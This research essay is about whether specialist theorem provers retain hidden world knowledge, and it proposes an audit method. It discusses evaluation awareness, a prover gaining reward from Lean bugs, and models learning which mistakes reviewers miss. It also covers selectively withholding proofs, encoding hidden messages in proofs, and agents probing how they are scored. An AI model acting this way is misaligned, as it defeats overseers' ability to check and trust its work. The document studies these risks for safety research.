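The first broad test was the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine, Chughtai and colleagues published in 2024. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering seven components of situational awareness. In one task, the model reads a short excerpt and has to say whether it comes from an evaluation or from deployment to users. Laine and colleagues found that chat models did better than their base models on the dataset, but not on general knowledge. Some of that gap may come from new information, since chat training tells a model that it is an AI assistant. Chat training probably also gives the model better access to what the base model had already read, and proof training could reduce that access.

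In 2025 Needham and colleagues built a larger test of whether models recognise evaluations. They asked nine frontier models to classify 1,000 transcripts collected from 61 sources, and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen evaluation a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents.

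Li and colleagues updated the test with 746 transcripts and 12 models. After each transcript, they asked the model up to five closed questions and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, with the four open models between 0.78 and 0.81. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

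The wording of the questions mattered a great deal. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the likely motivation behind transcripts from two benchmarks, one of programming tasks and one of professional work, it classified almost none of them as evaluations. When they asked where the same transcripts had come from, it classified more than 89% of them correctly. An auditor who had used only the first question would have concluded that the model could not recognize these evaluations. No single set of questions suited every model, so the team chose the best set for each one from a pool of 20. Using the questions Needham and colleagues had chosen for GPT-4.1 could lower a model's AUROC by up to 0.08.

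These tests use direct questions, so they measure what the model can recognise, not what it thinks about unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has looked at unprompted thinking in its tests of unreleased models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) introduces *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report in which Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

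Anthropic has published a narrower measurement, of how far awareness of a test shaped what a model did. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores this influence from 1 to 10. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. The forum user cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Both matter a great deal in deciding whether to trust a safety test. Domain isolation is a stricter standard, because an isolated prover should lack the knowledge altogether, whether or not it would act on it.

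Written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what a model has learned, and it may be becoming less reliable. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was for problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a given subject out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. A prover's notes on a proof could therefore leave out AI laboratories even if its weights encoded information about them.

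Instead of questioning a model and reading its answers, researchers can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that such probes could distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all six models tested, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Probing requires access to the weights, so outside researchers can't use it on the leading commercial models, but they can use it on Goedel-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover.

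### What proof training does to earlier abilities

Chung and colleagues' study of Goedel-Prover-V2 is the closest thing to an audit of a specialist prover. The prover began as Qwen3-32B, a general model, which its developers fine-tuned on 1.8 million formal examples and then trained with reinforcement learning on Lean. Chung and colleagues measured the loss of tool use that Breen and colleagues had complained about, then tried to reverse it.

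Their main test outside mathematics was the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The model reads descriptions of software functions, such as checking the weather or searching a database, and must write a correct call to the right one. Another part of the test offers only functions that don't fit the request, and the model should call none of them. The table gives the percentage correct on each part. The first column of scores covers one of the leaderboard's two main groups of tasks.

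| Model | Correct function calls | Correctly makes no call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89.4 | 80.0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 after fine-tuning | 4.6 | 95.8 |
| The same, retrained on 100 examples | 83.8 | 21.7 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 after reinforcement learning | 18.1 | 91.3 |
| The same, retrained on 100 examples | 85.8 | 21.7 |

Fine-tuning on proofs cut the score from 89.4% to 4.6%, and training on just 100 new examples recovered nearly all of the loss. Each example recorded a model searching Mathlib for useful theorems and then writing a Lean proof. None involved weather services or databases. Chung and colleagues had Qwen3-32B do the searching, because the prover no longer could, and had the prover write the final proof, because Qwen3-32B's proofs almost never compiled.

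Chung and colleagues argue that the 100 examples revived an old ability rather than teaching a new one. Going from 100 examples to 18,000 brought no further gain, whereas a network learning from scratch should have kept improving. The ability also carried over to functions very unlike a theorem search. They add that it carried over from XML to JSON, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the instructions they print for the Mathlib tool already specify a JSON object inside XML tags.

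The experiment lacks a control. The prover went through the 100 examples 128 times, and nobody knows how much a network with no earlier exposure to function calls would have learned from the same training. It seems very unlikely that such a network would have reached 94% of Qwen3-32B's score, but only testing one could show this for certain.

In the right-hand column, the fine-tuned prover did better than Qwen3-32B at making no call when none was appropriate, but only because it hardly ever made one. The retraining exposed this by lowering the score to 21.7%. A safety audit that counts silence as a pass would likewise give a high score to a model whose ability was only suppressed.

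Developers may also undo the suppression without meaning to. The same 100 examples raised the fine-tuned prover's success rate on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, from 21.5% to 25.8% with 32 attempts per problem. A team might well add a search tool for that gain alone, and this would restore the prover's general tool use too.

Fine-tuning could affect knowledge of the world differently from function calling, which is a skill. *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing factual knowledge, though only of mathematics. Its multiple-choice questions cover 293 advanced problems, and each question asks which theorem or idea would be most useful for the proof. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's base model chose correctly 53.1% of the time. Accuracy was 32.5% after fine-tuning on proofs and 33.9% after reinforcement learning.

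Proof training more likely disrupted the prover's handling of multiple-choice questions than made it forget which theorems were useful. Over the same training, its success at proving the problems in Lean rose from 1.3% to 11.3%, and its score on a separate set of questions that asked for a number or formula rose from 25.9% to 37.0%. The scores also clearly depend on more than what the weights contain, because the final version's multiple-choice score rose by almost five points when Yuan and colleagues combined it with a search procedure, which leaves the weights unchanged.

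Some provers seem to handle English poorly. Yuan and colleagues gave four models a hint in ordinary language about which idea to use. Two general models proved more theorems with the hint, while two versions of the first Goedel-Prover proved substantially fewer. Those two versions also got about 20% of the multiple-choice questions right, roughly what guessing would give if the questions have five options, as the team's published example does. Both results suggest that plain English questions will underestimate these provers' knowledge, though neither shows that the knowledge is missing.

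The same pattern appears outside theorem proving. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) use the term "spurious forgetting" for a drop in performance that occurs when a model keeps the relevant knowledge but loses the link between that knowledge and the task. In experiments on a synthetic dataset, they traced the damage to the first steps of training on a new task. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites this work and an earlier finding that a different prompt can restore a lost ability, and concludes that accuracy at a single point in training cannot show whether knowledge has been erased or hidden.

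The obvious next step would be to compare a specialist prover's general knowledge before and after fine-tuning, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Developers report how many theorems their provers prove, and have little reason to test them on subjects like geography or AI companies.

### Attempts to remove knowledge on purpose

Unlearning methods change a trained model's weights to stop it from producing chosen information, such as instructions for making a weapon. If methods meant to erase knowledge fail to do so, there is little reason to expect proof training to erase it as a side effect.

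Deeb and Roger tested unlearning methods in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They took facts that a model had supposedly unlearned, chosen so that none could be worked out from the others, and split them in two. They then retrained the model on the first part and tested it on the second. If the model had truly lost the second part, retraining on the first should not have helped. But for facts the model had learned in pretraining, it brought back 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning.

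The split makes this a much better test than retraining and testing on the same facts, which would only show that the model can learn. It also shows that an attacker doesn't need all of a model's knowledge to restore it, since a few related facts may be enough to make the rest accessible again.

An engineer could use unlearning on a prover as an extra precaution, since hidden knowledge is presumably harder to use than accessible knowledge. But the result would not count as domain isolation. The alternative is to remove the material before pretraining, so the network never learns it.

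### Narrow training with wide effects

Training on one subject can also change how a model behaves on others. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Betley, Tan and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user had not requested and was not told about. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about a fifth of its answers were misaligned. For example, it gave harmful advice or argued that AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

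The controls help explain why. Models fine-tuned on secure code showed no such change, and neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. So the change depended on the apparent intention behind the flaws as well as the flaws themselves. A model can detect an intention to harm the user only if it already has some concept of users, harm and deception, which GPT-4o had from pretraining.

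Correct Lean proofs contain nothing comparable, so there is no particular reason to expect proof training to make a model malicious. But the result undermines the assumption that a prover's behaviour outside mathematics either stays as it was in the base model or fades away. Incorrect rewards are a more plausible source of trouble, because a prover rewarded for invalid proofs, like those that NanoProof's connection to Lean failed to catch, is learning to cheat. An audit could test whether this changes a general model's behaviour elsewhere by asking the base model and the prover the same non-mathematical questions.

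### An audit procedure

No one seems to have published a full audit of what a specialist prover knows about the world, but the methods exist, and anyone with the weights could combine them.

The auditor first writes several hundred questions, each with a short, definite answer, on subjects the prover should know nothing about: people and institutions, computers and networks, and AI systems and how developers test them. The auditor also writes two control sets. One covers mathematics in the same format, and a low score on it shows that the format is causing wrong answers. The other covers people and companies that the auditor has invented, so a score above chance means that the questions reveal their answers.

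The most important comparison is with a control prover pretrained without web text. The control should otherwise match the tested prover in design, size, tokenizer and proof training. Without it, an auditor can't tell whether a correct answer came from web pretraining or from clues in the question, or whether retraining recovered a fact or taught it for the first time. A second useful comparison is with the base model, because it shows how much world knowledge the model had before fine-tuning.

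A full-sized control is expensive because it means building the isolated prover that the audit is meant to inform. A small one such as NanoProof can be used instead, but any gap between its score and a large prover's may be partly due to size. NanoProof's pretraining text also mentions some people and institutions, so its score would not show how a prover with no knowledge of the world would do.

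Testing can begin with plain English questions, which are easy to ask. A correct answer is good evidence of knowledge, provided that the control fails the same question. A wrong answer, or a page of Lean, is very weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. The auditor should try several wordings on a separate set of questions and choose the best one for each model, as Li and colleagues did.

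Multiple choice scored by token probabilities removes the need for the prover to reply at all. The auditor enters the question, calculates how probable the network considers each possible answer as the next piece of text, and takes the most probable one as its choice. Long or unusual phrases are at a disadvantage here, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A common correction subtracts how likely the answer is without the question:

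score(answer) = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | neutral text)

The neutral text can be as short as the word "Answer". If the prover assigns "Luxembourg" a much higher probability after a question about the European Court of Justice than after the neutral text, it has some information that connects the court to Luxembourg. This method can detect knowledge that is too weak to appear in a written answer.

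A third test puts the questions into Lean. Provers have seen far more Lean than conversation during their later training, and Lean files have room for ordinary language. Chung and colleagues' example includes the whole Olympiad problem in English, in a comment above the formal statement. An auditor can use the same space for something else:

```lean
/-- The city where the European Court of Justice sits. -/
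def courtCity : String := "Luxembourg"
```

The comment goes between `/--` and `-/`, and the second line defines a piece of text. The auditor ends the prompt after the opening quotation mark and compares the probability of "Luxembourg" with that of "Brussels", "Strasbourg" and "The Hague". The prompt resembles an ordinary Lean file with one line left to complete.

Brief retraining is the most powerful of these tests. The auditor splits the questions as Deeb and Roger did, retrains the prover on one part, and tests it on the other. Chung and colleagues' experience suggests that a hundred or so examples may be enough. The auditor retrains the control in exactly the same way. If both models improve equally, the retraining has probably taught them how to answer this kind of question, or the two parts overlap. If only the prover improves, the extra knowledge must have come from its earlier training.

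In the last step, the auditor trains a linear probe. For each text, the auditor records the activations at one layer as a list of numbers h, then fits weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b separates two kinds of text, such as true and false statements about the world, or theorems from benchmarks and theorems from mathematicians' unpublished work. A high AUROC on new examples means that the information distinguishing the two kinds is present at that layer in an easily readable form.

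Probes are easy to misinterpret because they can rely on any difference between the two groups of theorems. If every benchmark theorem has a name like `imo_1959_p1`, the probe may just detect the name, and it would do so even in a prover with no knowledge of the Olympiad. The auditor should rename the theorems, match the two groups for subject and length, and train the same kind of probe on the control. A difference that remains after these steps shows that the information is present, but not that it affects the prover's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several studies that tested for such an effect by altering the activations associated with awareness of a test, and observed a change in behaviour.

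All tests that rely on the model's answers assume that it is not hiding what it knows. Li and colleagues point out that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested this assumption. Retraining and probes depend on it less, which is another reason to use them as well as plain questions.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a team has fine-tuned a general model on two million Lean proofs and wants to find out whether the resulting prover retains information about AI companies and how they test their models. The team writes 400 questions with four possible answers each and keeps 200 for retraining. It then tests the base model, the prover and a control on the other 200. When it asks the questions plainly, it leaves out the four options, so guessing almost never works. In the other tests, guessing gets 25% right.

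| Test (invented results, % correct) | Base model | Prover | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 81 | 1 | 0 |
| Multiple choice, token probabilities | 88 | 41 | 26 |
| Questions in Lean comments | 85 | 58 | 27 |
| Multiple choice after brief retraining | 88 | 79 | 29 |

On the plain questions the prover looks almost as ignorant as the control. The other rows tell the two apart. To compare them fairly, the team needs to allow for guessing. If the prover knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest among four options, its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. Solving for k gives

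k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

For the prover, k is about 21% with ordinary multiple choice, 44% with Lean comments and 72% after retraining. For the base model, which scored 88%, k is 84%. The prover has therefore kept most of what the base model knew, although it answered only two of the 200 plain questions correctly.

The control scored 29% after retraining, which corresponds to a k of about 5%, and even that may be luck. With 200 questions, the standard error of a score from pure guessing is about three percentage points, so a score four points above 25% is not unusual. Retraining therefore taught the control little or nothing about the test questions, and it can't explain the prover's 79%. If the control had also reached 79%, the team would have had to discard the result and write better questions.

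Bayes' rule shows how little the plain questions could have told the team. Say that before the audit it thinks there is a 90% chance that the prover has kept this knowledge. It expects a prover with hidden knowledge to fail the plain questions 95% of the time, and an ignorant prover to fail them every time. After a failure, the probability that the knowledge is still there is

(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 1) ≈ 0.895

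The team's estimate that the prover still has the knowledge has fallen from 90% to 89.5%. A failed test is good evidence of ignorance only if a prover with the knowledge would probably have passed. If the team thought that retraining would reveal hidden knowledge nine times out of ten, a failure on that test too would lower the estimate to about 46%. Isolation would still be only slightly more likely than not.

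## How knowledge of people and circumstances changes a prover's risks

A prover can fail in some ways without any knowledge of the world. For example, it could get credit for an invalid proof through a bug in Lean, and domain isolation would do little to prevent that. But isolation could make it much harder for a prover to mislead a reviewer or notice that somebody is testing it.

*Thoughts on Human Models* makes the fullest case for keeping knowledge of people out of AI systems. Kumar and Garrabrant, then at DeepMind and MIRI, wrote it about artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with broad abilities at or above the human level. They mention theorem proving only as an example of a task that has nothing to do with people. Some of their six arguments apply to a prover much better than others.

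### Independent audits

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people want from how they judge whether they are getting it. Suppose an AI system will design a transit network for a new city, and engineers first test the system on invented cities. If the system knows nothing about people, a design that looks good to the engineers probably is good. If it has a model of human judgement, it may have found a design that looks good but has flaws the engineers overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers, and whose score is then a weaker measure of how well they know the subject.

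The independence of a review can be described in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The more information a system's outputs share with the reviewers' judgement, the less independent the review is.

This argument is weak when applied to a proof's validity, which is checked by a kernel that flattery and persistence cannot affect. But much of a prover's training consists of finding out what Lean accepts, so the prover learns a great deal about Lean. If the software around the kernel has a flaw, the prover can find it during training without knowing anything about people.

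### Credit for unfinished proofs

In April 2025, Ren and colleagues reported that the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had unexpectedly solved 13 problems that the 671-billion-parameter version could not. The problems came from PutnamBench, a set of 658 university competition problems in Lean. The small model solved them in the mode where it writes a proof without first reasoning in English. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it solved 23 problems in this mode and only 11 with reasoning, although reasoning improved its overall score on every other benchmark in the paper. Ren and colleagues noticed that the small model often used Mathlib's tools for cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, and presented this as a skill discovered by reinforcement learning.

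The paper printed two of these proofs. A day after the release, Wang Jingting pointed out in *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat server, that both used the tactic `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing of substance. `apply?` searches the library for lemmas that fit the current goal, so that a person can choose one. If no lemma closes the goal, the tactic closes it with `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. *LeanTree* (2025), a paper on a proof-search tool, therefore counts both proofs as incorrect.

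Lean normally warns the user when a theorem depends on `sorry`. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, explain how this warning could fail to appear. Lean sorts types into levels called universes. In versions before 4.20.0, including the 4.9.0 that DeepSeek's team used, a mismatch between universe levels could interact with the hidden `sorry` and suppress the warning. `apply?` then reported success although no theorem had passed the kernel in the ordinary way. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three affected proofs, two for PutnamBench and one for miniF2F, a set of 488 mostly competition problems. Cardinal numbers in Mathlib carry universe levels, which may be why the small model used them so often, as one participant in the thread suspected.

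Another participant, Patrick Massot, objected to calling this a soundness bug, which is a flaw that makes the kernel itself accept a false theorem. Massot was right about the term, but the distinction makes no difference to a prover in training, because the reward depends on whatever the checking software reports. Ren and colleagues gave each proof a reward of 1 if the software accepted it and 0 if not. At each step they took 256 problems, generated 32 proofs for each, and compared every proof with the others for the same problem. In the standard version of this method, a proof's influence on the network depends on its advantage:

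A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the proof's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 32 rewards. If half of the attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1. If only one succeeds, its advantage is √31, or about 5.6. Training therefore most strongly reinforces whatever works on problems the prover rarely solves, even if it is a trick. Ren and colleagues also added accepted proofs to their fine-tuning data, so the prover could learn a trick that way too. None of this depends on knowledge of benchmarks or programmers, so a prover trained from scratch on Lean alone could learn the same tricks.

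Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, audited the small model's PutnamBench proofs by listing the axioms behind each one. A proof with a hidden `sorry` depends on an axiom called `sorryAx`. The audit removed 4 proofs that had passed the usual checks with 32 attempts per problem, and 8 with 128. When a tree search guided the attempts, the audit removed 11 and 19, though Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the difference to the search. They credit Ren and colleagues with reporting the exploit themselves, presumably in a later version of the paper. Axiom checks can also miss problems. According to the chat thread, Lean's own command for listing axioms would have shown nothing suspicious in the miniF2F proof.

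Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a different flaw, in stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean can evaluate an expression by following its definition or by running compiled code. When asked for a one-byte piece of a string at an enormous position, the definition gave an empty string but the compiled code gave the whole string. A proof could use both results to conclude that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof used `native_decide`, a tactic that relies on the compiler and leaves an extra axiom in the record, so the kernel was again not at fault.

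Trail of Bits, a security company, found this flaw while testing GPT-5.6 on code review, but DeepSeek's prover probably found its trick by trial and error. A model that can read Lean's source code and reason about how software fails has more ways to find such flaws than a prover that only sees which proofs Lean accepts. Removing text about computers from the training data might therefore help a little, but removing text about people would not.

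Better checking is a more direct remedy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using patched versions of Lean, inspecting axioms, and including the strictest available checks in the training reward. The Lean community has also released comparator, a checker that allows only a conservative set of axioms and rejects `native_decide`. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument also supports auditing the final proofs with a checker that played no part in training. The prover cannot have learned to exploit that checker's flaws unless the training checker has the same ones.

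### Statements, conjectures and explanations

The audit argument is much stronger for questions that people must judge, such as whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Mistakes here are common. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems, and got 4,833 warnings. Many of the problems overlap, so this is not an error rate. In 398 cases the checks certified a definite fault, such as a counterexample to the theorem or contradictory assumptions. Some faults come from Lean's conventions, under which 2 − 3 = 0 for natural numbers and 2/0 = 0. Others are omissions, such as a linear algebra theorem translated without the condition that the space is finite-dimensional.

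A prover can exploit a mistake in a formal statement without knowing who made it. A user reported on Lean Zulip (2025) that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had apparently solved one miniF2F problem only because its formal statement was wrong, an error that both the DeepSeek and Kimina teams had missed. Knowledge of people becomes a risk when a model writes the formal statements and people review them, because the model may learn which mistakes reviewers miss.

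An example with invented numbers shows how this could mislead a team. Suppose that 80% of a model's translations are right, and that reviewers approve 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The probability that an approved translation is right is

(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10) ≈ 0.97

Now suppose the team trains the model on the reviewers' decisions, and the model learns to make its mistakes where they rarely look. It is still right 80% of the time, but reviewers now approve 60% of the wrong translations. The probability that an approved translation is right falls to about 0.86. Reviewers also approve 88% of all translations, up from 78%, so the team would probably think the model had improved.

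A model could learn this from the reviewers' decisions alone, but one that already knew how mathematicians read would presumably learn it faster. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that isolation does not remove the problem entirely. If a team rejects and repairs a system every time reviewers catch a mistake, it selects for mistakes the reviewers miss. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts only when the team revises the system, not throughout training.

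People also judge which conjectures deserve attention and whether an explanation in ordinary language is good. A kernel cannot determine whether a conjecture is worth a year of somebody's work, so a system that proposes conjectures succeeds by interesting mathematicians. An explanation can read well and still misdescribe the proof, and few readers would check it against millions of lines of Lean. A prover trained only on formal mathematics cannot write such explanations. But if its users ask a general model to translate their problems and explain the results, the audit argument applies to that model, however isolated the prover is.

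### Bugs, manipulation and the other arguments

Kumar and Garrabrant's second argument is that a team may make programming mistakes even with a sound theory of safety, so it would be better if a faulty system's behaviour did not depend on human preferences. In their toy example, a sign error makes a system pursue the opposite of its objective. This could be catastrophic if the objective were human welfare, but a prover with the same error would only try to fail at proofs. The same is true of a prover built on a general model, as long as its reward comes from Lean. The argument applies better to general models used directly, because their developers also train them on human judgements.

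Manipulation is a more serious worry. A system with a good psychological model of people can predict which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will miss. This would help it hide its activities, break into systems that its developers thought secure, or persuade someone to help it. How much this matters for a prover depends on what it can send out. If a machine passes on only the prover's bare proof term, the prover has very little means of influencing anyone. A general agent with Lean tools has more, because it writes English to its user, edits files and runs code.

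Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that if a system cares about human values, an outsider could gain power over it by threatening those values. A prover trained only to find proofs has no such values for an outsider to threaten.

Another of their concerns is mind crime, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the mistreatment of morally relevant beings inside a computation. A system that models people in enough detail might create something that can suffer. But choosing a Lean tactic doesn't obviously require simulating a person in detail, even if the prover's base model was trained on novels.

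Their last argument is that a system built to predict people is more likely to develop parts that act like agents, because people are agents. They think the added risk is small. A prover might also develop such parts by learning to search for proofs, so isolation would remove only part of this risk.

### Knowledge of being tested

Situational awareness creates risks even for a system with a poor understanding of psychology. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that agents under evaluation had tried to learn how they were being scored. An agent can look for the scoring method only if it has some idea that it is being scored. DeepSeek's small prover exploited a bug in Lean without any such idea, because training reinforced whatever had worked. Its trick stopped working when Lean's developers fixed the bug, but an agent that understands it is being evaluated can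 look for another flaw.

A prover with this kind of understanding could also withhold proofs selectively. To withhold a proof when this would cause damage, it would need to distinguish a theorem that matters to somebody, such as one about the security of a payment system, from a textbook exercise. Information about whether anyone was checking its success rate would also help. A prover trained only on mathematics might classify both theorems as number theory and have no basis for treating them differently.

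The table shows what each kind of failure requires and which other safeguards are available.

| Failure | Knowledge required | Safeguards other than isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a bug in Lean by trial and error | How Lean responds | Patched software, axiom checks, a second checker |
| Finding a bug by reading source code | Programming | The same, and no access to the code |
| Exploiting a wrong formal statement | Mathematics | Expert review of statements and definitions |
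| Writing a wrong statement that reviewers miss | How people read mathematics | Independent translations by several people |
| Withholding an important proof | What matters to people, and perhaps who is watching | Attempts by unrelated provers |
| Influencing a reader | Language and psychology | Release of the bare proof term only |

### Overseeing a prover's reasoning

By 2021, Garrabrant had come to think that the 2019 essay left out the strongest reason for avoiding human models. In a conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, Garrabrant argued that a system without human models would be easier to oversee. Engineers with tools that show roughly what a network is reasoning about might learn to distinguish reasoning about physics from reasoning about people. Garrabrant thought it would be far harder to distinguish honest reasoning about people from reasoning about how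 to manipulate them. If a system's task doesn't require reasoning about people, engineers can treat any sign of such reasoning as a warning.

A theorem prover suits this plan well because proof search should rarely involve representing people. The plan would probably work less well on a prover built from a general model, because its network may represent people for harmless reasons, such as a mathematician's name attached to a lemma. Engineers would have to decide which of these signs to ignore.

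Shah agreed that human models make oversight harder but was more optimistic that it could succeed. Shah thought that a system's task mainly determines what it learns about people, though the kind of feedback matters too. Feedback on results can be independent of people, while feedback on how the system reached them tends to carry information about whoever gives it. Lean gives feedback only on results, so the prover is free to work in ways that people can't follow. Garrabrant acknowledged this risk in systems that do not learn their reasoning from humans.

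Shah also thought that isolation would become less safe as systems grew more capable. For a system somewhat smarter than people, Shah mostly accepted that ignorance of humans would prevent a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it can act against its developers. But Shah thought a vastly more intelligent system with its own goals might want more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world, including people, and it might learn very quickly. By Shah's account, neither Shah nor Garrabrant expected the approach to work out. Garrabrant still thought it was worth investigating because all the alternatives seemed unsatisfactory, while Shah would not have put resources into it.

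Even a weaker system may not be safe just because it knows nothing about humans. An audience member who asked about decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, suggested that a system that understood agents in general might attack whoever was running it without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant and Shah both thought that a plan of this kind should also exclude reasoning about agents, which is a problem for a prover because game theory is part of mathematics.

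### Withholding information about people

In the same year, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered withholding information about people for a narrower purpose, to get honest answers from a system trained to answer questions. If people reward the answers they think are correct, the system can earn the reward by answering honestly or by predicting what a person would say. The two strategies give different answers whenever people are mistaken, and predicting people might be easier to learn. A system with too little information about people to predict them might learn to answer honestly instead.

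Christiano doubted that this would work. Things that people make reveal something about how they think, so some information would leak in. The training answers alone might let a system work out how people understand the world. Christiano also disliked relying on a fixed set of secrets to control a system that keeps getting more sophisticated, and preferred methods that would work even on a system that understood people and its own training well. But he was willing to return to the idea if other approaches failed.

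A model that translates problems for human reviewers faces the choice Christiano describes, but a prover that gets its rewards from Lean doesn't, because it has no human answer to predict. Christiano's objection to relying on secrets applies to both. A prover in use for years would receive problems from many people, and their variable names and choices of topic would reveal something. Its operators could limit what it learns this way by keeping the weights fixed and starting each problem with no memory of earlier ones.

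### The case for human text

Knowledge of people makes certain harmful acts possible, but a system also needs some motive to carry them out. A specialist prover is rewarded in training for accepted proofs, and deceiving a mathematician would not normally increase its reward. A general model could have learned a great deal about deception and never use it. This is a good reason not to treat every prover with an internet-trained base model as dangerous. The argument is weaker for agents trained on many kinds of tasks, since some of those tasks may accidentally reward deception.

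Engineers can also restrict a prover's output, regardless of what it has learned. A program can delete comments, rename variables and release only the proof term. The provability oracle goes further and releases only a single bit. A released proof could still carry a hidden message. If it had 1,000 places where either of two steps would work, the choices could encode 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text. A human reader would be unlikely to notice such a message, let alone be persuaded by it, but another copy of the model might be able to decode it.

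The most important argument for human text is that developers can use it to teach a model how to behave, and why. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories of AI systems that behave well, and on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why), also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on that test but not on separate audits.

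A model without human language cannot learn from explanations like these. Developers can stop rewarding an isolated prover for using `apply?`, but they can't explain that it should report a flaw in Lean rather than exploit it. If training on specific cases generalises as poorly for provers as it did in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment, developers might have to find and close every loophole themselves. But the experiment did not involve theorem provers, and it leaves open whether lessons from written principles would survive long reinforcement learning on Lean proofs.

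Kumar and Garrabrant concluded that developers should do human modelling very well if it is a good idea and not at all if it is a bad one. Some specialist provers fit neither case. DeepSeek's larger prover, for example, inherited a general model's knowledge of people. Its base model had not yet received the training that teaches a chat model how to treat users, and its later training was about proofs.

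## Choosing training data for an isolated prover

A team that wants its prover to know nothing about people could start with a handful of axioms and have a program make up its own problems from them. This is the purest option, but so far it has produced only weak provers. Web text about mathematics is the most plentiful option, at hundreds of billions of tokens, but people wrote nearly all of it for other people to read.

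### Axioms and self-made conjectures

A prover that starts from axioms also needs statements to prove. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) used a single network to both propose the statements and prove them. Their system, Minimo, received only the axioms of one subject at a time: propositional logic, the arithmetic of natural numbers, or commutative groups. The network started from random weights, had about 8.45 million parameters and read text one character at a time.

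Since a random network writes gibberish, Poesia and colleagues used a program that works out which symbols could legally come next in a conjecture and lets the network choose only among those. Every finished conjecture is therefore a meaningful statement, though often a false one. Minimo then searches for a proof. In the first round it proved only 10–20% of its conjectures, which is very little to learn from, but failed searches also produce theorems. A search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 may prove 2 + 1 = 3 on the way, and Minimo relabels it as a successful proof of 2 + 1 = 3. Without this relabelling, the conjectures soon became too easy for Minimo to learn anything from.

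Each run had five rounds of 200 conjectures. In group theory, the average proof of Minimo's own conjectures grew from 2.67 steps to 5, and the longest from 4 steps to 9. Minimo also improved on problems from a logic textbook and from an online game that teaches Lean, without training on either. Only the final version could prove that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1 for all natural numbers, which requires induction.

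Minimo could not reuse its theorems, so every proof had to start from the axioms. It therefore made its conjectures harder mostly by making them longer. Its group theory conjecture with the longest proof would not interest any mathematician. It states that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))), where e is the identity element.

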